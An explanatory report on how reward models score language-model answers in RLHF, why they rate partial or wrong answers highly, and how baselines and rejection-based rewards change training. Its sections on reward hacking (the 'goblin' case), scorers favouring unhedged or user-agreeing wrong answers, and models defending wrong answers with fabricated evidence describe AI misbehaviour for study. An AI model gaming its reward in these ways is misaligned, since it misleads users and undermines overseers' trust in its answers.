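# Why reward models score weak answers highly, and how baselines change what a language model learns

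## How does a score on an answer change a language model?

Reinforcement learning is the stage of a language model's training in which developers score the text the model produces instead of giving it text to imitate. The model answers a prompt, a scorer gives the answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with high scores become more likely. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also called the RLHF Book, that this loop runs for many passes, often over thousands or millions of batches. The method became widely known through ChatGPT and is still a standard part of turning a text predictor into an assistant.

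The score is a proxy for the quality of an answer, which is harder to determine. A scorer can give a decent score to an answer that is only passable, leaves out half of what the user asked for, or is wrong. How that score affects training depends on its size and on the scores of the model's other answers to the same prompt. Most algorithms also subtract a number from the score before using it, but this only sometimes makes a difference.

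### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model in training, which assigns probabilities to answers to a prompt. Some algorithms treat each token as a separate action. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues for treating the whole answer as one action, since the scorer rates only finished answers. That simpler view is enough for most of what follows.

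A model that has only been pretrained is a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. Asked for the capital of France, it may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, because that is a plausible continuation of the text. Developers therefore first fine-tune it on examples of questions with good answers. According to Lambert's RLHF Book, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the template, used about 10,000 examples for this step, then 33,000 prompts to train a scorer, then 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Later recipes use many rounds and far more data, but their parts are recognisably the same.

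Before reinforcement learning starts, the developers save a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as a record of the policy's starting point. This copy is the reference model, written π0 in the formulas below.

### Where the score comes from

For most open-ended requests, nobody can write a formula for the quality of an answer, and people struggle to score answers consistently on an absolute scale. They find comparing answers easier, so labellers read two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The chosen answer and the rejected answer form a preference pair.

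A reward model turns a pile of such pairs into a scorer. It is usually a language model itself, often a copy of the fine-tuned one, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and answer together. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests. It supposes that each answer has a hidden positive strength and that an answer's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

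P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, a two-point lead to 88%, and a three-point lead to 95%.

Developers train the reward model by adjusting its weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, training tries to reduce the loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the reward model already scores the chosen answer two points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13 and the weights hardly change. If it scores the chosen answer two points lower, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is large. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero and a score of 1.5 does not by itself mean "good".

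Some tasks don't need a learned scorer. If a mathematics problem has a known solution, a short program can compare the model's final answer with it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule, which is a reward of 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The term comes from Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024 that used the method on roughly 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous with its reasoning model R1.

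A rule of this kind gives scores with a meaningful zero, and a confident tone cannot raise them. But it works only for answers that a program can check. R1's final training stage combined checkable reasoning problems with ordinary reward models for general requests. Essays and medical advice still need a scorer that has learned from judgements.

Someone also has to decide which answers the rule rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rule-based rewards on open-domain questions, using a policy of under a billion parameters. The rule that rewarded only exact matches did worst in each of three repeated runs, even on the exact-match measure it was supposed to improve. The gains came from a rule that gave partial credit for overlapping words. This is one result on a small model, and answer matching is a noisy signal, but it is a reason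 not to assume that rewarding incomplete answers is always a mistake.

### What the training aims for

The obvious aim would be the highest possible average score. With a learned scorer that tends to go badly: Ahmadian and colleagues report that optimising a reward model with nothing to hold the policy back degrades the coherence of its text. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference model:

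maximise (average of r(y) over answers y from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π0).

The second term is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. To compute the divergence here, we sample answers from the policy, divide each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every answer. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start contributes log 10, about 2.3, to the average. The weight β converts the divergence into points of reward, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model and leaves it less freedom to change in ways that raise the score.

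This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

In other words, each answer's new probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score and rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. The appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives this formula. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) − r(y)/β. That average equals the KL divergence between π and the distribution just described, minus the logarithm of the rescaling constant. The constant does not depend on π, so the minimum is where the divergence is smallest, which is zero and occurs only when the two distributions are identical. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) uses the same formula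 and credits it to Korbak and colleagues (2022).

In this solution, β determines how much a difference in score changes the relative odds of two answers. If the reference model gives two answers the same probability and one scores a point higher, the best policy with β = 1 produces the higher-scoring answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000 to one, so the lower-scoring answer practically disappears.

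The derivation assumes a policy that can represent any distribution, and real training stops after a finite number of steps, so the formula gives a target that training may not reach. Lambert notes that many reasoning runs with verifiable rewards now omit the penalty entirely. With β at zero, the formula no longer applies, and the objective favours the highest-scoring answers, however unlikely they are under the reference model.

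### One step of training

Nobody can jump straight to the best policy, because that would mean scoring every possible answer. Training gets there by sampling. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the scorer marks it, and the algorithm works out which small change to the model's weights would make that particular answer more likely. If the mark is good, it makes the change. If the mark is bad, it makes the opposite change. The size of the step grows with the size of the mark. This is a policy-gradient update, and in symbols

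Δθ ∝ (r(y) − b) · ∇θ log πθ(y).

Here θ denotes the weights and Δθ the change to them. The last factor is the direction that makes the answer y more likely, and the single number in the bracket multiplies it. Answers the policy did not write do not directly affect the step.

The b in the bracket is the baseline, a number subtracted from the reward before the update that does not depend on the answer being scored. The difference, r(y) − b, is called the advantage. The update makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An answer with a score of 1.5 therefore becomes more likely if the baseline is 1 and less likely if it is 2. Although a baseline can reverse the direction of a single update, it does not change the average update. Its purpose is to reduce the noise that comes from learning on a handful of samples. The simplest choice is a running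 average of all the rewards so far, which Ahmadian and colleagues describe as a strong baseline for how little computation it needs.

The algorithms in common use differ mainly in where they get this number:

- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come at each token, and uses the prediction as the baseline.
- RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each one the average reward of the others as its baseline.
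- GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) also samples a group of answers, subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced GRPO as a variant of PPO that uses less memory. GRPO saves memory by dropping the critic, which is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Either a rule or a reward model can score the answers in a group. In both cases, an answer's advantage is positive if it scored above its group's mean and negative if it scored below (*OR Else*, 2026).

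PPO and GRPO add several things to the basic formula, including a clipping rule that stops adjusting an answer's probability once it has moved far enough in one round. RLOO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before computing the advantage, while GRPO normally keeps it as a separate term. Evidence from ordinary preference training suggests that the one-line update is still adequate to reason with, despite leaving out these details. Ahmadian and colleagues tested PPO's components on 7-billion-parameter Llama models and found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and that removing it made no meaningful difference. Across their models and datasets, a plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, which measures how often a judge preferred its answers. Those models were fairly small and already wrote well before reinforcement learning began, so larger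 or longer runs could behave differently.

### When the score and the goal come apart

The update uses only the proxy reward, which is the score that a reward model or a rule gives an answer during training. The ground-truth reward is the quality that developers want. They can rarely measure it directly, so experimenters often simulate it with a second scorer that they keep out of training. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the ground-truth reward stalls or falls.

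OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild case in which mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward it had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, one of several that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to answers written without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only with it. OpenAI suspects that reusing the model's own outputs as later training data contributed to the spread.

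This fits the definition of reward hacking only loosely, because OpenAI does not call it that and did not measure any fall in quality. But the mechanism is the same. Developers wanted playfulness, the scorer gave extra points for a word that often accompanied it, and the updates made the model use that word more. An incomplete answer with a respectable score is much harder to notice than an odd word, which is easy to count.

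### A running example

Suppose a user asks how to back up a phone and how to restore it from the backup. The policy gives three kinds of answer. A complete answer explains both correctly, a partial answer explains only the backup, and a bad answer gives instructions that don't work. The probabilities and scores below are invented, but they follow a fairly common pattern in which the policy rarely gives a complete answer and the reward model scores a partial answer only slightly lower than a complete one.

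| Kind of answer | Probability | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.05 | 2.0 | 1.35 |
| Partial | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.85 |
| Bad | 0.35 | −1.0 | −1.65 |

The baseline here is the mean score, 0.05 × 2.0 + 0.60 × 1.5 + 0.35 × (−1.0) = 0.65. Subtracting it from each score gives the advantages in the last column. (GRPO would estimate the mean from a sampled group and then divide by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.) In this report, a "mediocre" answer is better than the policy's current average but clearly short of a full, correct answer. The partial answer is mediocre in this sense, and its advantage is positive.

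## Why do reward models give weak answers high scores?

The partial answer in the running example leaves out half of what the user asked for, yet it scores 1.5 against 2.0 for the complete answer. A reward model can give scores like these even when its training goes as planned. Developers ask labellers which of two answers is better, not whether either is good, and discard some of the labellers' choices. The reward model then learns whatever predicts the remaining choices, and length or a confident tone is often easier to learn than correctness.

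### Labels that only say "better"

Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, and add a number C(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the answer. For two answers to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers a to b is then

σ([r(x, a) + C(x)] − [r(x, b) + C(x)]) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)).

The offset C(x) cancels within each pair, so it changes neither the loss on any pair nor the likelihood of the dataset. Because C(x) can take a different value for each prompt, the scores can vary in far more ways than if a single constant were added to all of them. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, note the same property in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings of several items. Rankings determine the items' strengths only up to a positive scaling factor. A score is the logarithm of a strength,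 so multiplying all the strengths for a prompt by one factor adds one constant to all the scores for that prompt.

Suppose 100 labellers compare two answers on how to back up a phone. Neither answer works, but 73 labellers choose the one that is politely written. Another 100 compare two correct answers on how to restart a phone, and 73 choose the one with the clearer layout. Because the votes split 73 to 27 both times, the reward model fits them best when it scores the preferred answer about one point above the other. Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 fit the votes in both cases, so the polite answer that doesn't work can get the same 1.5 as the clear answer that does.

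A real reward model can't set each prompt's offset separately, even though the algebra allows it, because one network scores every prompt and what it learns from one pair carries over to others. If labellers compared broken instructions with working ones on other prompts, the network may give both of the broken backup answers low scores. But that depends on how the network happens to generalise, since no term in the loss corrects a wrong offset.

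### Rejections that never reach the reward model

Labellers could supply the missing information by saying when both answers are bad. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) gave them that option in a dataset built at Nvidia. Three to five labellers compared each pair and rated one answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. They could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. But they could choose "Neither response is valid" if both answers were so bad that picking a winner was pointless.

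The researchers then excluded those rejections from the data. Fewer than 10% of samples had under three usable annotations, but skipped tasks also contributed to that figure, so it is only a rough guide to how common rejections were. The exclusion makes sense for training a Bradley–Terry model, which requires a winner in each pair, but it also removes the only preference label annotators could use to indicate that an answer isn't good enough. If two of five annotators reject both answers and the other three slightly prefer the first, the pair can enter the training set as an ordinary win for the first answer.

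The same annotators also rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale, so the dataset contained judgements of single answers. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict these ratings and used it as the starting point for a Bradley–Terry model. The resulting model reached 93.7% accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer ranks the better of two answers higher, compared with 92.7% for the same kind of model trained from scratch. Ratings therefore seem to help with ranking, but the later training on pairs doesn't keep the scores on the rating scale. The ratings are also coarse, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs where both had the same helpfulness rating.

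An ordinary reward model can't represent a labeller's choice to reject every answer shown. Developers could keep these rejections by training on that choice, which is called an outside option.

### What the size of a gap means

In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores depends only on how often labellers agree on which is better, not on how much better it is. If a fraction p of labellers prefers answer a to answer b, the best-fitting gap is log(p / (1 − p)).

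In the running example, the half-point gap between the complete and partial answers corresponds to 62% of labellers preferring the complete one. The other 38% may never have tried to restore a phone, or may have liked the shorter text. An omission is easy to overlook because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. A spelling mistake is easy to see. If 95% of labellers prefer the version without it, the gap is about three points, so the reward model would lower the score about six times as much for the spelling mistake as for the missing half of the answer.

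*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) recounts a finding that models trained with human feedback learned to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it fabricated or cherry-picked. People approved of the answers more often, even though correctness barely changed.

Cleaning the data can distort the gaps further. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They raised it from 0.489 to 0.878 by dropping the 10% of tasks with the most scattered labels and the 22% of samples in which the average preference rounded to zero. The remaining labels more reliably show which answer is better, but many of the discarded samples could have taught the reward model that two answers were close.

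One possible remedy is to record how strong each preference is. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, asked GPT-4 to grade preferences on four levels, from "Negligibly Better/Unsure" to "Distinctly Superior". The grades spread across the whole range, while the gaps predicted by ordinary reward models clustered near zero. They then trained with the loss

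−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m),

where m is the graded margin. A pair whose gap is smaller than m has a high loss, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Accuracy rose only from 60.8% to 61.7% on the test set of HH, Anthropic's collection of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Wang and colleagues tried the same loss with strength labels from people and got no overall gain on RewardBench when training from scratch, with 91.5% in both cases. Multiplying each pair's ordinary loss by its strength worked better and gave 92.7%.

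These accuracies measure only whether the preferred answer scores higher, not whether the sizes of the gaps became more meaningful. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a subset that comes closer to testing this. Its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several equally good answers. A reward model gets credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the margin between right and wrong larger than the spread among the right answers. The leading models got between 67 and 91 out of 100 on this subset, so even good reward models still put sizeable gaps between equally good answers.

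### Features that are easier to learn than correctness

A reward model can lower its loss by using any feature that predicts the labellers' choices. Checking a fact takes knowledge that the model may not have and the labellers may not have used, but the model can count paragraphs without it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five such style features, including length and the number of line breaks.

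The forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* traces some of these shortcuts inside a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. Admitting ignorance or including a web link lowered the score. A commenter searched the training pairs for web links. In pairs where only one answer contained a link, labellers had rejected that answer 940 times and chosen it 199 times. The reward model had learned a real pattern in the labels and applied it where it made no sense. The post describes this reward model as poor, so the case is better evidence of how shortcuts arise than of how common they are in current systems.

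Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Four were recent and near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, including its leader, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. To study length, they generated an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length and a verbose correct answer to grade-school maths problems. The verbose answers averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the concise correct ones. A good reward model should rank the concise and verbose correct answers above the incorrect one equally often.

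The older model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but it usually ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one when the correct answer was verbose. Several of the newer models had the opposite problem. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and these models lost accuracy when the correct answer was long. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two other corrections for length each lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. A scorer that penalises length may also rank a partial answer above a complete one, because explaining both the backup and the restore takes more words than explaining the backup alone.

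Confidence had a larger effect. When Fein and colleagues added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at ranking them above incorrect ones fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated without a hedge. Training on such scores would tend to reward a policy for dropping its hedges when its answers are wrong.

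The researchers also tested reward models on prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They used only questions on which the model ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. With the suggestion, the models scored the wrong answer above the right one in 24% to 63% of cases. The leaderboard's top model did so in 31%.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these errors without retraining. They found the direction in the model's internal activations that separated, for example, hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. This helped with length and hedging and barely changed average accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did not work for agreement with the user, probably because agreeing is often right, so the signals for agreement and correctness overlap. Even a successful correction may help only a little. When the researchers used the scorers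 to pick the best of 64 maths answers, removing the length direction raised accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Most of these experiments used questions with checkable answers, so the size of the errors may be different for essays or advice.

Some reward models' scores also depend little on what the user said. In *Lost in the Context*, Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on HH, then deleted increasing amounts of the conversation before each answer. Deleting 90% of the conversation lowered accuracy only from 72.0% to 68.5%. But they deleted from the beginning, and the information that matters tends to come near the end, so the remaining tenth may often have contained the user's question. They also edited a few conversations so that a good answer no longer fitted, and in one case its score rose from 2.87 to 2.95. Those two scores may not be comparable, because they come from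 different prompts and C(x) may differ between them. A cleaner test would check whether the unsuitable answer still scored higher than a suitable answer to the edited prompt.

Replacing learned preferences with a hand-designed reward doesn't necessarily help. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines several rewards meant to make models more accurate. The FactGRPO reward rose with the number of filler claims in an answer, because its factuality term outweighed its relevance term. The FAITH reward favored brevity. The FLAME reward ranked the original model's answers above those of the model FLAME produced.

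### How well current reward models recognise a correct answer

RewardBench 2 is a broader test. Its factuality subset has 475 prompts written by people, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing would get 25%. Some of the inaccurate answers came from models told to insert subtle errors. Malik and colleagues list 21 top scorers, whose accuracy ranged from 67.4% to 87.2%. These scorers detect many errors, but even the best ranked an inaccurate answer first on about one prompt in eight. Two language models supplied the labels, and the researchers kept an answer only if both agreed. The set may therefore contain some wrong labels and probably leaves out the most ambiguous cases.

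The leading model on the list, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, shows a telling spread:

| What the scorer has to detect | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| An answer that stays on topic | 98.4% |
| An accurate answer | 84.6% |
| A correct solution to a maths problem | 77.6% |
| An answer that obeys a precise instruction | 66.3% |

The partial answer stays on topic, and a trained reward model detects this almost perfectly. The subsets differ in difficulty, so the table doesn't prove that topic counts for more than correctness when the two conflict. The pattern also isn't universal, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that the researchers prompted to act as a judge, scored higher on maths (89.8%) than on staying on topic (80.5%).

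Better accuracy on RewardBench 2 helps most when the reward model picks the final answer. Across 113 reward models, the average score on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when each model chose the best of 16 answers. But when reward models were used to train policies with PPO, those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, provided they came from the same model family as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts.

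A reward model's mistakes would be less dangerous if its scores showed how likely they were to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives a 70% chance of being the best, about 70% are the best. Thies and colleagues tested calibration on RewardBench 2 by turning each set of four scores into four probabilities and comparing these with how often the answers were correct. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate too, but the link was weakest for maths and precise instructions, where, the researchers suggest, one small slip can make a good-looking answer fail completely.

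Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to the answers and checked whether the statement that scored highest matched the reward model's correctness on the question. The rank correlation was at most 0.35, and for the older DeBERTa model it was practically zero.

Even perfect calibration on RewardBench 2 would not fix the first problem. Every set of four answers includes a correct one by design, and adding the same C(x) to all four scores doesn't change the probabilities. The test therefore measures confidence about which answer is best, and a reward model could pass it without any information about whether that answer is acceptable.

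### Moving the zero

In early work on training from human feedback, InstructGPT's developers shifted the reward model's output so that answers written by their labellers scored zero on average. Because the shift was the same for every prompt, a positive score doesn't show that an answer is better than a human demonstration.

Suppose the human answer scores 3 on the phone prompt and −3 on a question about tax, so the average is zero, as required. A phone answer that scores 1 now looks good even though it is two points below the human answer to the same question, and a tax answer that scores −1 looks bad even though it is two points above. The shift sets the average human score to zero but doesn't remove the differences between prompts.

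Zero would be a poor standard even if every prompt had the same offset, because it would mark the average quality of a collection of demonstrations. Some demonstrations are careful and others are careless, so an answer can be better than a careless one and still be wrong. A useful answer can also fall below the average.

### Does training need a zero?

Reward scores have no fixed zero, but this doesn't affect the plain average update, which compares answers to the same prompt and so uses only differences in score. If we subtract 3 from every score in the running example, the scores become −1.0, −1.5 and −4.0. The mean falls from 0.65 to −2.35, and the advantages are still 1.35, 0.85 and −1.65. The exact solution of the objective with a KL penalty doesn't change either. Adding an offset C(x) to every score multiplies every answer's weight by exp(C(x)/β), and rescaling the probabilities to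 sum to one removes that common factor. Errors in the differences between scores still affect training. An offset doesn't change the half-point gap between the complete and partial answers, so it also leaves any error in that gap that comes from inattentive labellers or a bias about length.

The defence also fails when developers use the scores themselves rather than the differences between them. Developers often use reward models to filter training data, for example by keeping only answers that score above 1. With the original scores, this filter keeps the complete and partial answers. After the shift it keeps none, even though both sets of scores fit the preference data equally well. A fixed threshold can therefore keep almost every answer on one prompt and almost none on another.

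Non-linear transformations cause a subtler problem. Some developers squeeze scores into a bounded range to limit reward hacking, and the function σ is one way to do it. The effect on the running example depends on the offset:

| | Complete | Partial | Bad | Gap from complete to partial, as a share of the gap from partial to bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 20% |
| Original scores after σ | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 12% |
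| Scores shifted by −3, after σ | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 53% |

Squeezing the original scores makes the partial answer look almost as good as the complete one, but if the scores are shifted first, the missing half of the answer counts for much more. The labels don't favor either version of the scores, yet a policy would have quite different incentives depending on which version it was trained on.

The zero also matters when someone must decide whether the best answer is good enough to use. In their best-of-16 tests, Malik and colleagues treated the highest-scoring answer as the model's response, however good or bad it was. An offset doesn't affect which answer scores highest, because it is the same for all sixteen. But with the running example's probabilities, sixteen draws contain no complete answer 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶). The highest-scoring answer is then almost certainly a partial one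 with a score of 1.5, and on another prompt a complete answer could get the same score.

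## Can a reward model learn what is good enough?

A reward model trained only on comparisons between pairs of answers can rank answers but can't show whether the best one is good enough. Researchers have tried to supply this information by letting labellers reject every answer, by labelling single answers as right or wrong, and by learning from users' reactions.

### Letting labellers reject every answer

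Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train a reward model on data that includes rejections, the kind of label that Nvidia's researchers collected and then excluded. A labeller sees a prompt with one or more answers and either picks the best or rejects them all. Rho and Lee treat rejection as another option, called the outside option, and apply a model that economists use for decisions such as whether to buy a car and which one.

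The model assumes that the labeller values each option at a fixed amount plus random noise, and picks the option with the highest total. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The probability of choosing an option is then the exponential of its fixed amount, divided by the sum of the exponentials of every option's fixed amount. This formula is called the multinomial logit, and it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when there are two answers and no option to reject.

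Only differences between values affect these probabilities, so Rho and Lee can set the value of rejection to zero on every prompt. An answer's reward R(x, y) is then the distance of its value above or below that of rejecting everything:

P(y chosen) = exp(R(x, y)) / (1 + S)

P(all rejected) = 1 / (1 + S)

Here S is the sum of exp(R) over the answers shown, and the 1 is exp(0), the term for rejection. Dividing the first line by the second and taking logarithms gives

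R(x, y) = log P(y chosen) − log P(all rejected).

At a reward of zero, labellers are as likely to choose the answer as to reject everything. If they see only one answer, 50% of them accept it at a reward of zero, 82% at 1.5 and 27% at −1.0. The standard an answer must meet to score zero can differ between prompts, since labellers may forgive a small error in a poem but not in a factual answer.

Rejections also settle the offset C(x), which ordinary pairs leave open. Suppose labellers see the complete and partial answers from the running example together. The table compares the original scores with the same scores shifted by −3:

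| Scores of the two answers | Complete chosen | Partial chosen | Both rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.5 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| −1.0 and −1.5 | 23% | 14% | 63% |

Among labellers who choose an answer, 62% prefer the complete one in both rows, but the rejection rates are very different.

Training maximises the log-likelihood of the labellers' choices. A labeller who chooses answer y contributes R(x, y) − log(1 + S), and one who rejects everything contributes −log(1 + S). The second expression rises when S falls, so training on a rejection lowers the scores of all the answers the labeller saw.

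This gives the reward a fixed zero but doesn't correct for flaws that labellers overlook. If 82% of them accept the partial answer because they never try to restore the phone, its reward is still 1.5. The model also relies on the assumption that the odds of a labeller choosing an answer over rejection don't depend on which other answers are on the screen. That may be false here, because a labeller who reads the complete answer next to the partial one is more likely to notice the missing half. Rho and Lee consider the assumption a tolerable approximation.

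### How rebalancing shifts the zero

Developers often rebalance a dataset when one label is much rarer than the others. Suppose labellers choose each of two answers 40% of the time and reject both 20% of the time. If a developer duplicates rejections until each outcome makes up a third of the examples, the reward model learns from data in which labellers seem harder to please than they are.

Manski and Lerman worked out the resulting error in 1977, and Rho and Lee apply their result. If Q is an outcome's share of the original choices and H is its share of the rebalanced data, the learned reward is

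R′ = R + log(H(answer) / Q(answer)) − log(H(rejection) / Q(rejection)).

In this example the two logarithms lower every score by 0.69. An answer that 62% of labellers would accept has a true reward of 0.5, but the reward model scores it −0.19, which classes it as unacceptable. The ranking doesn't change, because every score shifts by the same amount. Throwing out rejections shifts the scores upwards instead, and the shift grows without limit as the share of rejections in the data approaches zero.

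Rho and Lee advise developers to keep the original proportions and use them to guide training. Frequent rejections of both answers suggest that the policy needs more fine-tuning on good examples. If labellers almost never reject both, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model may be enough.

### Why more samples need a higher threshold

Rho and Lee tested their reward model on film reviews from IMDB. They fine-tuned a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to write positive reviews, then used negative reviews as prompts. In place of human labellers, a sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1. Rejection scored 0, and the label was the option with the highest score after random noise was added. The noise was so large compared with the scores that, by the formula above, a simulated labeller shown only one continuation, scored −1, would still accept it 27% of the time.

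The researchers then used the reward model, trained on 10,000 of these choices, for best-of-N sampling. They counted a false acceptance when the winning text had a positive reward but the classifier rated it negative. False acceptances rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32, even though the average quality of the winning texts improved.

This happens because each extra sample is another chance for the reward model to make a mistake. Suppose a prompt is so hard that the policy never writes an acceptable answer, and the reward model wrongly gives 5% of the answers a positive score. The chance of a false acceptance is then 5% with one sample and 81% with 32. On easier prompts, the extra samples also include good answers, which can outscore the overrated ones.

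To keep the risk at 5% with 32 samples, the threshold has to be high enough that only 0.16% of the bad answers pass. Rho and Lee find the threshold τ for N samples from the equation

F(τ)^N = F(0),

where F(r) is the share of answers to hard prompts that score r or less. The left side is the chance that none of N answers beats the threshold, and the right side is the chance that a single answer fails to beat zero. In their experiment the threshold rose from 0.260 for four samples to 0.748 for 32.

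Of the 500 prompts tested, the hard ones were those where significantly fewer than 5% of 150 sampled answers had a positive reward. The calibration therefore relies on the same reward model whose mistakes it is supposed to catch. If the reward model often overrates bad answers to a prompt, that prompt won't count as hard.

Their sampling method, best of mini-N, draws answers in small batches. After each batch it compares the best answer so far with the threshold for the total number drawn, and stops if the answer passes. If no answer has passed when the budget runs out, the system can return the best one anyway or decline to answer. The table shows the results with up to 32 samples:

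| Method | False acceptances | Acceptable answers turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 | 210 | 74 |
| Two batches of 16, rising threshold | 63 | 548 |
| Two batches of 16, threshold of zero | 225 | 73 |

The rising threshold cut false acceptances by 70%, but it also turned down about a third of the acceptable answers. Rho and Lee call the loss of quality negligible because the mean ground-truth reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. For a system that declines to answer when nothing passes, the loss is much larger, since it would decline in 884 of the 2,000 cases in their results. (They describe a test set of 1,000 prompts, so the proportions are safer to use than the counts.)

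Keeping the threshold at zero saves time because the system stops at the first batch with a positive score. This reduced the average time by over 22%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, but led to slightly more false acceptances than best of 32.

The film reviews are a narrow test, but researchers have found the same problem in mathematics and programming. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to maths solutions that pass an imperfect checker. Suppose the checker accepts every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones. If a quarter of the policy's solutions pass, about 3% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If only one in 64 passes, about 64% of the accepted solutions are wrong. When human experts rechecked accepted solutions, the share of wrong ones did rise with the number of attempts the policy had needed.

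*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most the number of samples times the checker's false-positive rate. The loss is therefore small when the budget is small. For example, four samples with a 1% false-positive rate lower the success rate by at most four percentage points. Larger budgets can do harm if mistakes are serious. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) considers errors such as code that passes its tests but contains a subtle bug. When a false positive does four times as much harm as a correct solution does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even if computing is free. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, once an extra sample stops helping, no later one will help.

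A stopping rule can work without judging whether a response is acceptable. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) rejects fixed thresholds because reward scales vary so much between prompts, and instead sets a benchmark aimed at results competitive with best-of-N sampling. This approach can save samples, but it doesn't help if even the best of N responses is unacceptable.

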